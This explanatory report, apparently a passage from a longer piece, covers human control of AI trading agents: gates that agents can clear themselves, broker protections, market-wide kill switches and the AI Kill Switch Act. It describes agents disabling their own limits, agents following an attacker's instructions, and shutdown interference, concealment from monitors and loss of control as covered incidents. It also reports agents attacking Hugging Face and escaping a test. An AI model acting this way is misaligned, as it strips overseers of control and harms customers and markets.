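- give the change an expiry date, after which the old limit returns unless someone renews it

Without an expiry date, a temporary increase in a limit tends to become permanent. The reviewers should also see every override since the last review. If a risk manager has approved the same exception 20 times, either the limit is wrong or the approvals have become a formality.

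Staff should also consider tightening limits when they review them. If they meet only after a false halt, the threshold can only rise. A yearly meeting on a fixed date, when nobody is losing money from a halt, gives them a chance to lower it.

### Agents that can clear their own gates

Developers seldom separate these powers for AI agents, according to the October 2026 survey in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*. The survey scored 26 options-trading systems, including eight interfaces that brokers offer to agents, using their public code and documentation.

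| Who decides whether an order goes ahead | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agent, with no gate | 10 |
| The agent, behind a gate that it can clear, that is off by default, or that a setting removes | 7 |
| A person, who has to approve every order | 3 |
| Ordinary code, with the model able only to veto | 2 |
| Nobody, because the system only gives advice | 4 |

So 17 of the 26 can trade without a mandatory human step. Nine of the 26 are little-known projects chosen for their variety of design, and excluding them raises the share to 13 of 17.

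The order gate at the broker tastytrade doesn't separate the powers. Its interface requires a trial run before each order and issues a token valid for 60 seconds, but the same agent that requests the token can use it to place the order. The trial run may catch a careless mistake, but it won't stop an agent pursuing the wrong goal or following an attacker's instructions. On Robinhood, the customer can tell the agent to skip the approval step, and the open-source project schwab-mcp has a documented setting that removes its own.

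The other powers are no better protected. Only five of the 22 systems that can place orders have monitoring with a kill switch outside the model. Ten enforce a per-order limit outside the model. In seven more, the agent can clear or disable the limit, which in effect lets it change its own threshold.

These figures describe documented designs, and a broker may have other controls that it doesn't publish. The market access rule requires US brokers to have some. One person scored the first 13 systems, and the other 13 were scored with help from a language model, so individual ratings could be wrong.

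Requiring approval for every order doesn't solve the problem either. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation both require it, but a customer could still approve a trade with unlimited potential losses. If an agent leaves out the protective half of an options trade, the customer sees an ordinary order that brings in money. And if an agent sends 40 orders a minute, the approver has only 1.5 seconds to review each one.

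The survey recommends sending the confirmation through a channel that the agent doesn't control and showing the broker's calculation of the maximum loss. The approval should also include a digest, a short code computed from the order, so that changing the order afterwards makes the approval invalid. For an agent that trades often, it seems more practical to approve a set of limits once and require a person's approval only for orders outside them.

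### What brokers leave to the customer

A customer who connects an agent to a retail broker usually bears the losses from the agent's mistakes. Finder, a financial comparison site, reviewed the disclosures of five US platforms and found that all of them place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The platforms differ in what they provide to limit that risk.

| Platform | Protection in the disclosures |
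|---|---|
| Coinbase for Agents | A separate sub-account, with customer-set limits on capital, permitted assets and trade size |
| Public | The customer approves each agent before it goes live |
| Robinhood | A separately funded account, a notification for each trade, and a way to disconnect at any time |
| SoFi (through Composer) | The customer sets the trading rules in advance and can test them on past data |
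| Webull | The agent connects to the main account, and the disclosures describe no separate one |

Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. Its support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, but only after the trade. The insurance that covers US brokerage accounts pays up to $500,000 if a broker fails and assets go missing, but it doesn't cover bad trades. In June, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and Finder found no public reply.

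Limits on transaction size would help more than notifications. In February 2026, a crypto bot named Lobstar Wilde, whose developer had told it to "make no mistakes", tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. A cap of, say, $100 on each transfer, enforced outside the bot, would have stopped this. Finder writes that none of the brokers' safeguards would have, since the bot wasn't a customer of any of them and the mistake took seconds, but that is true only of notifications and disconnecting by hand.

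A private customer typically holds all four powers alone, so nobody else can refuse an override. A delay can partly replace a second person who could refuse. The customer might make tighter limits take effect at once and looser ones only after 24 hours, which gives someone who has just lost 10 percent of their savings a day to reconsider before risking more. Few platforms seem to offer this, but a customer who runs a separate trigger program can build it in.

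### Market-wide switches and the AI Kill Switch Act

The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation froze together. No single operator can make every agent in a market do that, but a public authority might be able to.

In her June speech, Breeden described the Bank of England's experiments with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The experiments simulate AI traders to find out which design features lead them to act as a herd. She said the work could also explore whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She gave no results and did not commit to introducing such a switch.

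A market-wide stop would halt healthy agents along with faulty ones and leave positions unhedged across the market. It would also make the restart problem larger, because hundreds of agents resuming at once with the same information might all sell again.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would act on the AI system instead of the market. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running or shut it down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Most operators of trading and control agents would fall below those thresholds, but many depend on models from companies that exceed them.

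The draft dated 13 July would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. They also include loss of control, where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

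The draft makes stopping easier than restarting. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft gives no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so the power to restart is largely undefined.

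Such an order would probably come too late for a fast trading failure. An agent losing money at Knight's average rate would lose $100 million in ten minutes, and the Secretary would still have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use the law quickly enough against cyber intrusions and more likely to misuse the power. He also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. This last objection is partly valid for any mandatory standard, though Knight and Citigroup both fell short of a fairly basic one.

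The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that used an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The draft defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. The third-party requirement would still be an obstacle.

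An order would affect operators even though they aren't its target. If a company had to shut down a model, every agent that relied on it would stop at the same time, even those working properly. The draft requires the company to notify operators only "to the extent practicable". An operator should therefore have a closing program or a fallback controller that works without the model, which would also help during ordinary provider outages.

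The bill is not yet law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. On 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office on 3 January. Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, also supports a kill-switch requirement and hopes for AI legislation before then, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the bill doesn't pass by 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
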